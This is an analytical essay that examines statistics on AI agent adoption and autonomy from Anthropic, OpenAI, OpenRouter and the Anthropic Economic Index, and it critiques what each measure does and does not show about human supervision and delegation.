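Manual approval has since become less common. By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. On August 14, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and small-team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

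This changes what a statistic about automatic approval means. In the February study, automatic approval meant that actions went ahead without a person's consent. Under the new default, they still do, but another model screens them. A rising share of automatically approved sessions would show that people are approving actions less often, but not whether dangerous actions are getting through more often.

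### Supervision of agents that businesses build

The API half of the February study covers a wider range of agents, including ones that businesses build for their own customers. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls. Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. It classified 73% as apparently involving a person and 0.8% as irreversible.

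Human involvement was lower on harder tasks. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

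All of the figures for human involvement are upper bounds because Claude tends to overcount it. Anthropic is less clear about what the 80% measures. In the main text, it uses the figure for safeguards of any kind, but in a footnote it describes the figure as an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight. These differ because an agent can have restricted permissions with nobody watching it. The safest reading is that 73% is the upper bound on human involvement, and that 80% may also be too high if it includes human approvals that never happened.

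Anthropic does not say whether its 0.8% estimate for irreversible actions is more likely to be too high or too low. With nearly a million calls in the sample, chance variation is negligible, but irreversible actions are so rare that small classification errors could change the estimate substantially. If Claude wrongly labeled just 0.4% of reversible actions as irreversible, about half of the actions labeled irreversible would actually be reversible. If it instead missed half of the irreversible actions and mislabeled no reversible ones, the true share would be 1.6%.

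If the 0.8% figure is accurate, agents take 8 million irreversible actions in every billion tool calls. Most are probably as ordinary as Anthropic's example, an email to a customer. But if even one in a thousand were a serious mistake, there would be 8,000 serious mistakes that nobody could simply reverse. The study does not report how often a person was involved in irreversible actions. If they were like other calls, at least 27% of them, or more than 2 million per billion tool calls, would have had no human involvement.

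At that rate, an agent that makes 300 tool calls would take an average of 2.4 irreversible actions if these were spread evenly across all work. The actual number varies by task, and an agent that edits code may take none while one that answers customers may take dozens. Anthropic also had Claude score actions for risk and autonomy, and found few groups of actions that scored high on both. Some of the most autonomous groups were routine monitoring, with very low risk scores. Others involved agents that traded cryptocurrency on their own, although Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real.

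## How much use has moved from ChatGPT to an agent?

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code cover people who already use an agent, so they don't measure how many others still only chat. OpenAI can compare the two groups because it sells both ChatGPT and Codex. In their June 2026 study, Johnston and colleagues measured how far OpenAI's customers had moved from ChatGPT to Codex. They separated individual users (on free or paid personal plans) from organizational users (on Business or Enterprise plans).

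Among individuals who used ChatGPT or OpenAI's agent, Codex, in the 28 days to June 11, fewer than 1% used Codex. Among organizational users the share was 17.3%, up from just above zero in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time*. Yet Codex produced 16.5% of individual users' output tokens and 63.3% of organizational users'. Among OpenAI's own staff, it produced 99.8%.

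### The average engineer and engineers as a group

Johnston and colleagues found the same split within single professions. At organizations with good records of job titles, the average engineer got 26.8% of their output tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of all those engineers' output tokens combined.

The average counts every engineer equally because it is the mean of their individual Codex shares, while the total counts heavy users for more because it pools everyone's tokens. If three engineers use only ChatGPT and receive 1,000 tokens each, and a fourth uses only Codex and receives 23,000, the average Codex share is 25%, because three people have a share of zero and one has 100%. Codex's share of the total is 23,000 out of 26,000, or 88%.

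The researchers explain the real data the same way, saying that most people in most jobs don't use Codex at all and the rest use it heavily. Among legal staff, Codex made up 1.9% of the average user's usage and 17.6% of total usage. The average share for engineers had grown fivefold since the start of the year, so it must have been around 5% in January.

Companies need the total to plan computing capacity, but the average is the relevant figure for how many workers have changed how they work. Neither figure measures the number of agent runs, because one overnight job can produce more tokens than a hundred short ones.

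### Agent use inside ChatGPT, and chat inside Codex

These shares count all Codex use as agent use and all ChatGPT use as chat. But only 60.3% of Codex turns used a tool, and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns did, so the shares probably misclassify some use of both products.

ChatGPT is so much larger than Codex that the agent use counted as chat could involve more turns than Codex handles in total. If ChatGPT handles more than about 2.8 times as many turns as Codex (60.3 divided by 21.9), most of the tool-using turns across the two products are in ChatGPT. The paper doesn't give the numbers of turns, but fewer than one in a hundred individual users had used Codex, so ChatGPT almost certainly exceeds that ratio. A single web search also counts as tool use, so this doesn't show that most autonomous runs happen in ChatGPT. Still, the 1% and 17.3% figures measure adoption of Codex more than adoption of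 agents.

### Are people giving agents longer tasks?

Johnston and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-5 mini, to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person without AI, counting only hands-on work. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests of at least one hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

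These are shares of users, not of requests, so they can rise simply because people use Codex more often. Suppose every request has a fixed 1% chance of being an eight-hour task. Someone who sends n requests in a month then has a

1 − 0.99ⁿ

chance of sending at least one such task. That comes to 2% for 2 requests and 26% for 30. If the typical user went from 2 requests a month to 30, the published figures would look almost exactly as they do, although the tasks themselves had not become any longer.

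The paper doesn't compare the share of all requests that were long in December with the share in May, which would settle this directly. It reports the length of individual requests only by their position in a conversation, and only for May 2026, so these figures can't show a trend. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work, probably because people hand over the main job first and then ask for corrections.

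The one-hour figures allow an indirect test, however. If all users sent the same number of requests and the mix of tasks never changed, both thresholds would imply the same growth in requests per user. Instead, the rise from 35.4% to 70.2% at the one-hour threshold implies about 2.8 times as many requests, while the rise from 2.1% to 25.6% at the eight-hour threshold implies about 14 times as many. Still assuming equal requests per user, more frequent use can explain the one-hour rise but not the eight-hour one, so eight-hour tasks must have become about five times as common relative to one-hour tasks.

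The test's weak point is its assumption that all users are alike. A few people send hundreds of requests and many send one or two, and these occasional users keep the one-hour figure low however many requests the others send. If use is uneven enough, growth in requests alone can reproduce both results. In a standard model of uneven use (a gamma distribution of request rates), this requires very unequal use and roughly 25 times as many requests per user in May as in December. That rise is possible but seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI also opened Codex to people on its free plan during this period, and newcomers who were only trying it out would have lowered the average number of requests. Most likely people both used Codex more and gave it bigger jobs, but the data do not show how much each contributed.

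The December figure is also based on very few people. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, from early 2026, reported that Codex had 1.6 million weekly users, more than triple the number at the start of the year, so it had about half a million in early January. A 0.1% sample of half a million is 500 people, and 2.1% of those is about ten. The monthly sample may have been larger, since more people use a product in a month than in a week, but it was reduced by including only accounts that share their data for training. With ten people out of 500, the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%. The published figures give an increase of about twelvefold, but that multiple is very uncertain. Even if the December share was 4%, the increase would be sixfold, which is too large to be a sampling accident.

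### How good are the time estimates?

To check the estimates, Johnston and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its answers had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest people to solve each problem, and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. The model can usually distinguish hard problems from easy ones, but its estimates account for only about 42% of the variation in solving times.

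A correlation also tests only whether longer tasks get longer estimates, not whether a task estimated at eight hours would take a person eight hours. The model's estimates were generally longer than the recorded times, which the researchers attribute partly to comparing them with the fastest competitive programmers. Contest problems are a poor test of the eight-hour threshold because they are self-contained and people solve them in contests lasting a few hours, so the check includes little or nothing near that length. An eight-hour request to Codex might be to build a small application inside a company's existing code, where much of a person's time would go into understanding that code.

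If the model overestimated by the same proportion in every month, the trend would still be right even though the levels were wrong. A bias that grew over time would be more serious. OpenAI says in its summary of the study that the judging model had access to transcripts of Codex sessions. If newer versions of Codex do more work for the same request, the longer transcript might lead the judge to rate the request as bigger. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it could not have been detected from the contest problems. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

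Even a perfect estimate would describe only what people asked for, not how long the agent worked or whether it succeeded. The finding is good evidence that more people now try to delegate large jobs, which is a precondition for long autonomous runs, but it doesn't measure how many such runs occur.

### Parallel runs, running time and saved skills

Johnston and colleagues also looked for signs that people had reorganized their work around agents, such as running several at once. In the week before June 11, 63.9% of individual Codex users and 67.4% of organizational users never had two turns running at the same time, and most of the others peaked at two. Just over 10% of all users ran three or more agents at once at some point that week.

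Two turns in different conversations count as parallel if they overlap for more than 30 seconds, a low bar that a person can meet by asking a quick question while waiting for another answer. The figure also reflects each user's busiest moment of the week, so it has the same weakness as the task-length finding, because a person who uses Codex more has more chances to reach a high peak. Most users outside OpenAI, then, still worked with one agent at a time, and running several at once was routine mainly inside the company.

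A second sign is total running time. Outside OpenAI, the median user ran Codex only intermittently during the day, but at the 99th percentile, daily running time rose by about 25% among organizational users and about 50% among individuals over the period tracked in spring 2026. The measure adds up overlapping turns, so four agents working at once for two hours count the same as one agent working for eight. The increase could therefore come from longer runs, more runs, or more runs at the same time, which would have different implications for how closely people supervise the work. Like the Claude Code data, this measure doesn't show whether the longest runs have grown.

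The use of skills grew fastest. Skills are saved instructions that let an agent repeat a kind of work, such as a team's monthly report, without a fresh explanation. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11. On the later date, the share was 25.7% among individuals and 30.4% among organizational users.

The count includes skills that OpenAI ships with Codex, such as image generation, so some of these users had saved nothing themselves. But Johnston and colleagues found that the increase came especially from skills that users or their organizations wrote and skills that come with plugins, add-on packages that can also connect Codex to services such as Google Drive. Someone who writes down a procedure for an agent presumably expects to hand over that job again. Writing it down is also a step toward running the job on a timer with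 nobody present, though Johnston and colleagues don't report how many people went on to do that.

### Growth among non-developers

According to OpenAI's summary, the number of non-developers using Codex in early June 2026 was 137 times its August 2025 level among individual users and 189 times among organizational users. Non-developers were still a minority. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that knowledge workers other than developers made up about 20% of Codex's weekly users in early June and were growing more than three times as fast as developers. In Johnston and colleagues' more detailed breakdown, which also separates out personal use, developers were about two-thirds of organizational users and 60% of individual users.

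The way the researchers grouped users may exaggerate the growth multiples. They labeled each user by their main use of Codex in the 30 days before June 11, then traced those users back to August. Someone who tried Codex in August and stopped by spring had no recent requests to label. If the August count excludes such people, it is too low and the growth looks too large, both for developers and for everyone else.

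OpenAI's enterprise data show the same contrast from a later starting point. Between February and the summer of 2026, weekly Codex users grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and in recruiting, and 26-fold in marketing, compared with fivefold in engineering. A high multiple can reflect a small starting number, since a department that grows from 1 user to 108 adds far fewer people than one that grows from 1,000 to 5,000. The average legal worker's 1.9% Codex share in June is a better measure of how far the profession had moved to Codex.

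### The August enterprise reports

These departmental figures come from *Enterprise signals*, which OpenAI published in August. According to the report, Codex also accounted for 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers generated across Codex and ChatGPT in June. Johnston and colleagues' study reported 63.3% for the same month and a slightly different group of customers, so the August figure confirms the earlier result but isn't evidence of growth since. The confirmation isn't independent, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, objected that every metric in the June study came from OpenAI, and the same is true of the August report.

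OpenAI explains in a post that accompanied the report, *From assistance to execution* (2026), that the 64% reflects both how often people use Codex and how much output each task produces. The figure would rise if the agent wrote more text per task, even if nobody delegated more work.

The August report also shows how unevenly companies use AI. OpenAI ranked its enterprise customers each month by output tokens per active user and compared the top 10% with the middle 10%. The top group generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle group in January and 8.3 times as many in June. Use at typical firms grew too, but only by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8 over the past year, depending on the industry. OpenAI concludes that many organizations are still using simple chat assistants. So the gap between heavy and ordinary users exists among companies as well as engineers, and the leading firms contribute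 far more to the total behind the 64% figure than their share of users would suggest.

An earlier edition, OpenAI's *B2B Signals* (2026), put the gap at 3.5 times in May. That edition defined leading firms by the 95th percentile of AI use instead of the top 10%, so the two numbers don't show that the gap more than doubled in three months. The comparison between January and June is safer because it uses one definition throughout. In the May edition, leading firms sent 16 times as many messages to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as typical firms did, a far wider gap than in their AI use as a whole.

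In the August report, 21% of weekly users at the top firms used plugins and 19% used skills, compared with 9% and 3% at typical firms. Both skills rates are lower than the 30.4% that Johnston and colleagues found among organizational users, probably because their June study counted only people already using Codex.

### ChatGPT Work and the blurring of the two products

In July 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent inside ChatGPT that carries out multi-step office tasks, and folded the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app. It then began reporting the two agents' users as one number. Together they had 10 million weekly users by July 21, compared with just over 5 million for Codex alone in early June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). The combined number was more than 35 million at OpenAI's developer conference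 on September 29, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), and had passed 40 million by mid-October, according to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026).

On the day of the conference, *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) put the company's total audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Agent users were therefore about 3% of the total, and chat remained far more common. Three months earlier, fewer than 1% of individual users had used Codex even once in four weeks, so the share of people using an agent has risen several-fold since the study.

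It is harder to tell how much behavior changed, as 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) argued in July, when the combined count was rising by about a million a day. OpenAI did not divide the total between the two products or explain what counted as active use. Some of the new users could be ChatGPT customers who had triggered an agent feature for the first time. The article adds that OpenAI was encouraging heavy use at the time by suspending its five-hour usage limits on paid plans and resetting customers' allowances at each milestone. Those promotions may have inflated the July numbers, but they are a less convincing explanation for the 35 million in September, when the count had more than tripled again.

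Weekly agent users include both someone who asks ChatGPT Work for one short document and a programmer who runs five agents all day. If most new users are like the first, agents' share of tokens will have grown much less than their share of users. The latest token share in the August reports is from before ChatGPT Work launched, so it can't show whether this happened.

The launch also makes the study's method harder to repeat. Johnston and colleagues could treat Codex use as agent use and ChatGPT use as chat, with some error on each side. A later study that used the same division would count every task in ChatGPT Work as chat, and could show agents' share falling while their use was growing. To continue the series, OpenAI would have to classify use by what the model did, such as how many tool calls it made in a turn or how long it ran before a person stepped in.

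## What do token counts from a model router show?

OpenRouter is a router that lets developers connect a program once and then switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and dozens of other companies. Both chatbots and agents send requests through it, so OpenRouter can sort traffic by patterns in the requests instead of by product. OpenAI's published figures haven't sorted usage this way since the company put an agent inside ChatGPT.

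In August 2026, when it announced its sale to the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter was processing over 10 trillion tokens a day for more than 10 million developers and companies (OpenRouter, 2026). Co-founder Chris Clark estimated that 28 trillion tokens a week, less than half that rate, was about 1% of the world's language-model use, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026).

The logs behind OpenRouter's studies include the timing, size and tool use of each request, but not its text. A separate program labels about 0.25% of requests by subject, using the first 1,000 characters of the prompt. The labeled requests come from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount.

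### The December 2025 study

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), analyzed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. It described a shift toward "agentic inference", in which models write text and also act "through planning, calling tools, or interacting across extended contexts". This definition is loose enough to include a long chatbot conversation. The researchers did not count the requests that met it, but followed several indirect signs instead.

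| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens handled by reasoning models | Negligible, early 2025 | Over 50%, November 2025 |
| Average input tokens per request | About 1,500, early 2024 | Over 6,000, late 2025 |
| Average output tokens per request | About 150, early 2024 | About 400, late 2025 |
| Programming's share of tokens | About 11%, early 2025 | Over 50%, November 2025 |

Some of the starting dates are uncertain. Aubakirova and colleagues date the growth in request length from early 2024 in one place and late 2024 in another. They also say consistent subject labels began only in May 2025, so the 11% figure for programming may date from spring rather than the start of the year.

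The share of tokens handled by reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, is the weakest of these signs because it includes tokens from simple chats. If a company replaced the older model behind its chatbot with a reasoning model, the share would rise even though nobody had started using an agent.

Longer inputs are better evidence of agent use, because agents send files and tool results back to the model. Most of the growth in input length came from programming, where requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens. But a person who pastes a long document into a chat also sends a long input.

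Aubakirova and colleagues also tracked the share of tokens from requests that ended in a tool call, which is the most direct sign of agent use. They say this share is rising but show it only in a chart, without percentages.

The study concluded that the median request was already part of an agent-like loop. Its evidence does not support this, because averages and token shares are a poor guide to the typical request. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones, so if programming had half the tokens, it had only about 20% to 25% of the requests. OpenRouter's later data also count against the claim. Software that behaved like an agent produced only 8% of tokens in October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The study's forecast that agents would soon account for most use was more accurate,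 at least for tokens.

### Why agent runs use so many tokens

A short formula gives the number of tokens an agent reads when it resends its whole context at every step. Suppose a run starts with c tokens of context, and each step adds d more. The model reads c tokens at the first step, c + d at the second and c + 2d at the third. Over n steps it reads

nc + dn(n − 1)/2

tokens in all.

A coding agent might start with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and files, and add 1,000 at each of 100 steps. Because the model processes the whole context again at each step, the run uses 5.95 million input tokens. A chat of five messages that starts with 500 tokens and adds 500 each time uses 7,500. The agent run therefore counts for about 790 times as much as the chat, although its context at the last step is only 109,000 tokens long. About 98% of the run's input tokens are repeats of text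 the model had already processed.

If the same agent works for 200 steps instead of 100, the total rises to 21.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many. So a rise in agents' tokens can come from more runs or from somewhat longer ones, and the total alone doesn't show which.

### Growth during 2026

OpenRouter's weekly token count rose 46-fold, from 5.4 trillion in the week of December 1, 2025, to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). The starting figure may be low. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), a post about the earlier study, reported that OpenRouter had handled more than a trillion tokens on every day of the previous week. From a base of 7 trillion a week, the increase would be about 36-fold.

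To separate agents from people, OpenRouter scores each API key (the code that identifies a customer's software) from 0 to 1 every month. The score combines seven signals, including how often the key's requests call tools and how quickly those requests follow one another. OpenRouter labels keys that score 0.5 or more "agentic", those below 0.25 "human" and the rest "mixed".

Agentic keys accounted for 19% of tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. On February 6, they used more tokens in a day than human keys for the first time, at roughly half a trillion each. By August 10, agentic keys were using 7.3 trillion tokens a day and human keys 1.4 trillion, a ratio of about 5 to 1. The ratio reached 8.3 to 1 in late November. Human use nearly tripled between February and August, so agents were adding to chat on OpenRouter rather than replacing it.

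The shift is smaller by the other measures in OpenRouter's report. In November, agentic keys accounted for 54% of spending but only 21% of requests. In October, their average request had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for human keys. These figures imply an average of about 23,000 tokens per request across all keys, roughly four times as many as in late 2025. The 46-fold growth in tokens would then come from about 11 times as many requests, with the average request about four times as long.

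Request counts still overstate the number of agent runs, because one run makes many requests. OpenRouter reports an average of 112 turns per conversation for agentic keys and 6 for human keys, apparently counting each request to the model as a turn. At the average request lengths, an agentic conversation uses about 9.7 million tokens and a human one about 21,000, a ratio of 460 to 1. This is lower than the 790 to 1 in the example of the coding agent and the short chat, but of the same order of magnitude.

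It also allows a rough count of conversations. If each agentic conversation uses 460 times as many tokens as a human one, but agentic keys use only 8.3 times as many tokens in total, there must be about 55 human conversations for every agentic one. Agents can therefore use most of the tokens on OpenRouter while accounting for a few percent of conversations. The estimate combines October averages with a November ratio, leaves out mixed keys, and depends on how OpenRouter groups requests into conversations. Some "human" conversations may also come from programs that send single questions to a model without using tools. Still, moderate errors would not make agentic conversations the majority.

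### How caching changes the comparison

When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, providers can reuse their cached work on that text, and they charge less for those tokens. On OpenRouter, the average uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and the average output token costs 28 times as much.

Cached tokens still count in full toward OpenRouter's totals. The documentation for OpenRouter's *Data API* defines token counts as input plus output, and a breakdown in OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) includes cached tokens in the input. In that breakdown, cached tokens made up just under 90% of all agentic tokens in September 2026, up from about 60% in January. Most of the rest in September was newly read input, and only about 1% was output. For human keys, new input was the majority and output was about 12%.

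In late September, agentic keys used about 700 tokens for every 100 that human keys used. By these percentages, excluding cached tokens (text that models reread) lowers the agentic figure to a little over 70 and the human figure to between 62 and 100. The human figure is a range because new input and output made up at least 62% of human-key tokens. Models therefore read and wrote roughly as much new text for agents as for people.

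Agents received fewer output tokens than human keys, about 7 for every 12. The 1% figure is rounded, but it would have to be 1.7% for the two to be equal. OpenAI's Codex shares count only output tokens, so rereading does not inflate them. Codex's 63.3% share among organizational users and OpenRouter's 79% therefore measure different things, and the higher OpenRouter figure does not mean that its customers rely more on agents.

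Spending is a useful intermediate measure because cached tokens count at their low price and tokens from free models count as zero. Agentic keys' share of spending rose from about a fifth in December 2025 to 54% in November 2026. Between early January and the week of November 9, the price per million tokens fell from $1.00 to $0.12 for agentic keys and from $0.82 to $0.41 for human keys.

Between early January and late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold but spending on them grew only 8.4-fold, because the average price fell by 84%. Changes in how customers used models caused most of that fall, and price cuts by providers caused a smaller part, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026). Using token growth to forecast spending would therefore greatly overstate how fast spending will grow.

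### Free models and heavy applications

Free models may make the token counts less reliable. Developers use far more of a model when it is free, and companies sometimes give away a new model for a few weeks to attract them. xAI offered a coding model free for a time during the 2025 study, so Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their comparison of programming providers.

Free models matter less in the 2026 data. Only one model marked as free, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, was among the ten most used over thirty days in OpenRouter's November rankings. Its 18.5 trillion tokens equaled about 2% of October's 790 trillion total. Free models outside the top ten would add to that share, but they cannot explain the 52-fold growth in paid tokens or the growth in agents' share of spending.

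A few popular applications could also dominate the data. In mid-September, OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) listed Hermes Agent first among applications that allow usage tracking, with 1.61 trillion tokens. Hermes is an open-source agent that keeps memory between sessions and can start jobs on a schedule. The coding agents Claude Code, Kilo Code and Cline came next. By mid-November, the top three were Hermes Agent with 2.06 trillion tokens, Claude Code with 1.39 trillion and Kilo Code with 1.16 trillion.

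OpenRouter was then processing about 26 trillion tokens a day. The application counts cover at least one day, the shortest period in the rankings, so Hermes accounted for at most about 8% of tokens and the top three applications together for at most about 18%. No single tracked application could have produced the agentic majority, though an application that does not allow tracking could be larger.

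Use is more concentrated among models. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, released in October, handled 58 trillion tokens in one week in mid-November, nearly a third of the total. If its price doubled or a cheaper rival appeared, OpenRouter's token count could change sharply even if people gave agents the same number of tasks. Each provider also counts tokens with its own software, so the same text can produce different totals on different models. This makes small changes in the totals hard to interpret, but the effect is far too small to produce a 46-fold rise.

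### Are OpenRouter's customers typical?

OpenRouter's data leave out people and companies that go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so the scale of the data does not make the customers representative. Aubakirova and colleagues nevertheless call the data "a representative lens" on how people use language models. In late 2025, OpenRouter was handling a trillion tokens a day while OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion, according to Aubakirova and Midha. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, adds that the data also leave out models that people run on their own computers.

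Router users tend to be developers who compare models and watch prices. Developers adopted agents early, so agents probably account for a larger share of use on OpenRouter than among AI users in general.

Roleplay, in which a model speaks as a fictional character, is mostly chat, so its popularity on OpenRouter makes agents look less common. It made up about 52% of the tokens that went to open-weight models (those anyone can download) in the 2025 study. Open-weight models had about a third of all tokens late that year, so their roleplay alone was roughly a sixth of everything on OpenRouter. That is a good reason to doubt that OpenRouter's customers are typical, but it can't explain why agents' share is so high.

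The trend has a similar weakness because new customers may account for part of it. OpenRouter served more than 5 million developers in December 2025 and more than 10 million developers and companies by August 2026. If many newcomers joined to run an agent such as Hermes, agents' share would rise even if no existing customer changed their habits. It would also rise if people moved their agents to OpenRouter from another provider, though that wouldn't increase the number of agents worldwide. The published figures don't separate old customers from new ones, so they can't show how much of the rise came from people switching from chat to agents.

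The companies behind the data also benefit from good news about agents. a16z invests in AI companies, and OpenRouter earns more when its customers send more requests. Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for a reported $7.5 billion (Riley, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal*), and the 2026 report appeared after the purchase. These interests are a reason for caution about headlines such as the one in the 2025 study that calls agentic inference "the new default". They are less of a reason to doubt the totals, because OpenRouter publishes daily token counts for the 50 most used models, which outsiders can download and add up. Outsiders can't check the labels on API keys this way, because OpenRouter keeps individual customers' data private.

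### What an "agentic" label measures

OpenRouter found that the keys it labeled agentic used a tool in 80% of their requests, compared with 1% for the keys it labeled human. The median gap between requests was 8.5 seconds for agentic keys and 47 seconds for human keys. OpenRouter assigned these labels partly based on tool use and the time between requests, so the differences show that the two groups are far apart but are not independent evidence that it sorted them correctly.

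The label also applies to all of a key's tokens. If a company used one key for both a customer-service chatbot and a coding agent, enough activity from the agent would lead OpenRouter to count the chatbot's conversations as agentic too.

A bigger problem for estimating the number of autonomous runs is that the signals do not measure supervision. OpenRouter acknowledges that a person could be closely supervising an agentic key. For example, a programmer might use Claude Code through OpenRouter, giving it a small task every few minutes and reading each result. Because the agent makes tool calls seconds apart, the key would probably count as agentic, just like the key of someone who leaves an agent working overnight. The median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's data lasted only about 45 seconds, so many of the tokens behind the 79% may come from short, supervised turns.

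## How far has delegation to AI spread beyond programming?

Programmers took up agents first, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample. The longest public record of how people delegate other work is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that Anthropic launched in February 2025 to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Anthropic, 2025). The June 2026 edition was the latest on Anthropic's dashboard as of mid-November.

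### Automation and augmentation

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) describes five ways people work with Claude, and Claude assigns each sampled conversation to one of them. Two count as automation, in which the user hands over the task. In a directive conversation, Claude completes the task with little back-and-forth, as when asked to translate a document. In a feedback loop, the user returns with corrections. The other three count as augmentation, in which the user works through the task with Claude by learning about a subject, developing a piece of work step by step, or asking for comments on something already written. About 3% to 4% of conversations fit neither group.

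| Data collected | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not yet studied |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | About 44% | 53% | Sharply lower, no figure in the main text |

The first report's split was 57% augmentation to 43% automation, according to eWeek's *Understanding AI’s Impact on the Economy*. That is close to the January row with unclassified conversations excluded. The 53% for February comes from the marketing news site PPC Land, and the 44% beside it is the remainder if 3% of conversations again fitted neither group. The June 2026 edition doesn't update the overall split in its main text.

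### Why the chat share rose and then fell

In August 2025, automation overtook augmentation in Claude chats for the first time. Directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% of all chats in eight months. Appel and colleagues suggest that better models needed fewer corrections, or that people had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. They add that the user base may also have changed.

Part of the rise came from Anthropic's switch from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 as the model that sorts the conversations. When Appel and colleagues ran the August data through the older model, they still found a rise in directive use, but the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. If 4% of conversations still fitted neither group, augmentation would have been about 51%, and automation would not have overtaken it.

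By November the automation share had fallen four points, back to 45%. *Economic primitives*, the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), attributes the fall mainly to people developing work step by step with Claude, which new features such as file creation and memory may have encouraged. But Anthropic had also changed the sorting model again, to Sonnet 4.5. The fall is no larger than the difference between two sorting models' results on the same August data, so it may not reflect any change in behavior.

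The next edition, *Learning curves*, found another small rise in augmentation in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that by then coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of chat conversations, partly because of winter holidays, while personal use had risen from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up.

Anthropic also says that coding is moving from chat to automated workflows on the API. A programmer who once worked through a bug with Claude in chat and now hands it to Claude Code is delegating more, but no longer appears in the chat figures. The chat share can therefore stay flat while delegation grows across Anthropic's products. The size of this move is unclear. *Learning curves* reports that chat's share of computing tasks has fallen 18% since August, but the published shares, about 37% in August and 35% in February, imply a fall of only about 5%.

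The sharp fall in API automation is poor evidence that businesses took work back from Claude. Each API record is a single request and its response, sometimes taken from the middle of a longer session. By February, Claude Code made up a large part of the sampled traffic, and it splits one coding job into many small requests. A request from the middle of such a job might look like a person refining work, even if no person was involved. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, an explanation that Anthropic's main text doesn't give.

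*Learning curves* found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work step by step with Claude, and less likely to give it directive tasks. Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more. These users may delegate in Claude Code instead, where people with long experience use automatic approval more.

### Handing over a task without handing over decisions

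Automation, as the index defines it, differs from autonomy. "Translate this paragraph into French" is a fully automated request because the user hands over the task and takes no further part, but it leaves Claude few decisions to make. Anthropic therefore added a separate autonomy score, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), which Claude assigns after reading the conversation.

In November 2025, about three-quarters of API requests were automated, compared with 45% of chats, but chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Many API requests are narrow jobs, such as sorting emails under fixed labels. Within chat, people seem to give Claude no more autonomy when they ask for help with software than when they ask for help with everyday life, since both kinds of request scored about 3.5 for autonomy.

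The difference appears when people use an agent. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic compared Claude Code with a group that combined ordinary chats and sessions in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared.

About two-thirds of the gap, or 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork when they wanted the same kind of output. This was clearest for blog posts. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single human prompt. The rest of the gap arose because Claude Code users make more things that involve many choices, such as apps.

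Users choose Anthropic's top-tier Opus models for 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But the gap was still 0.26 points among conversations served by the mid-range Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

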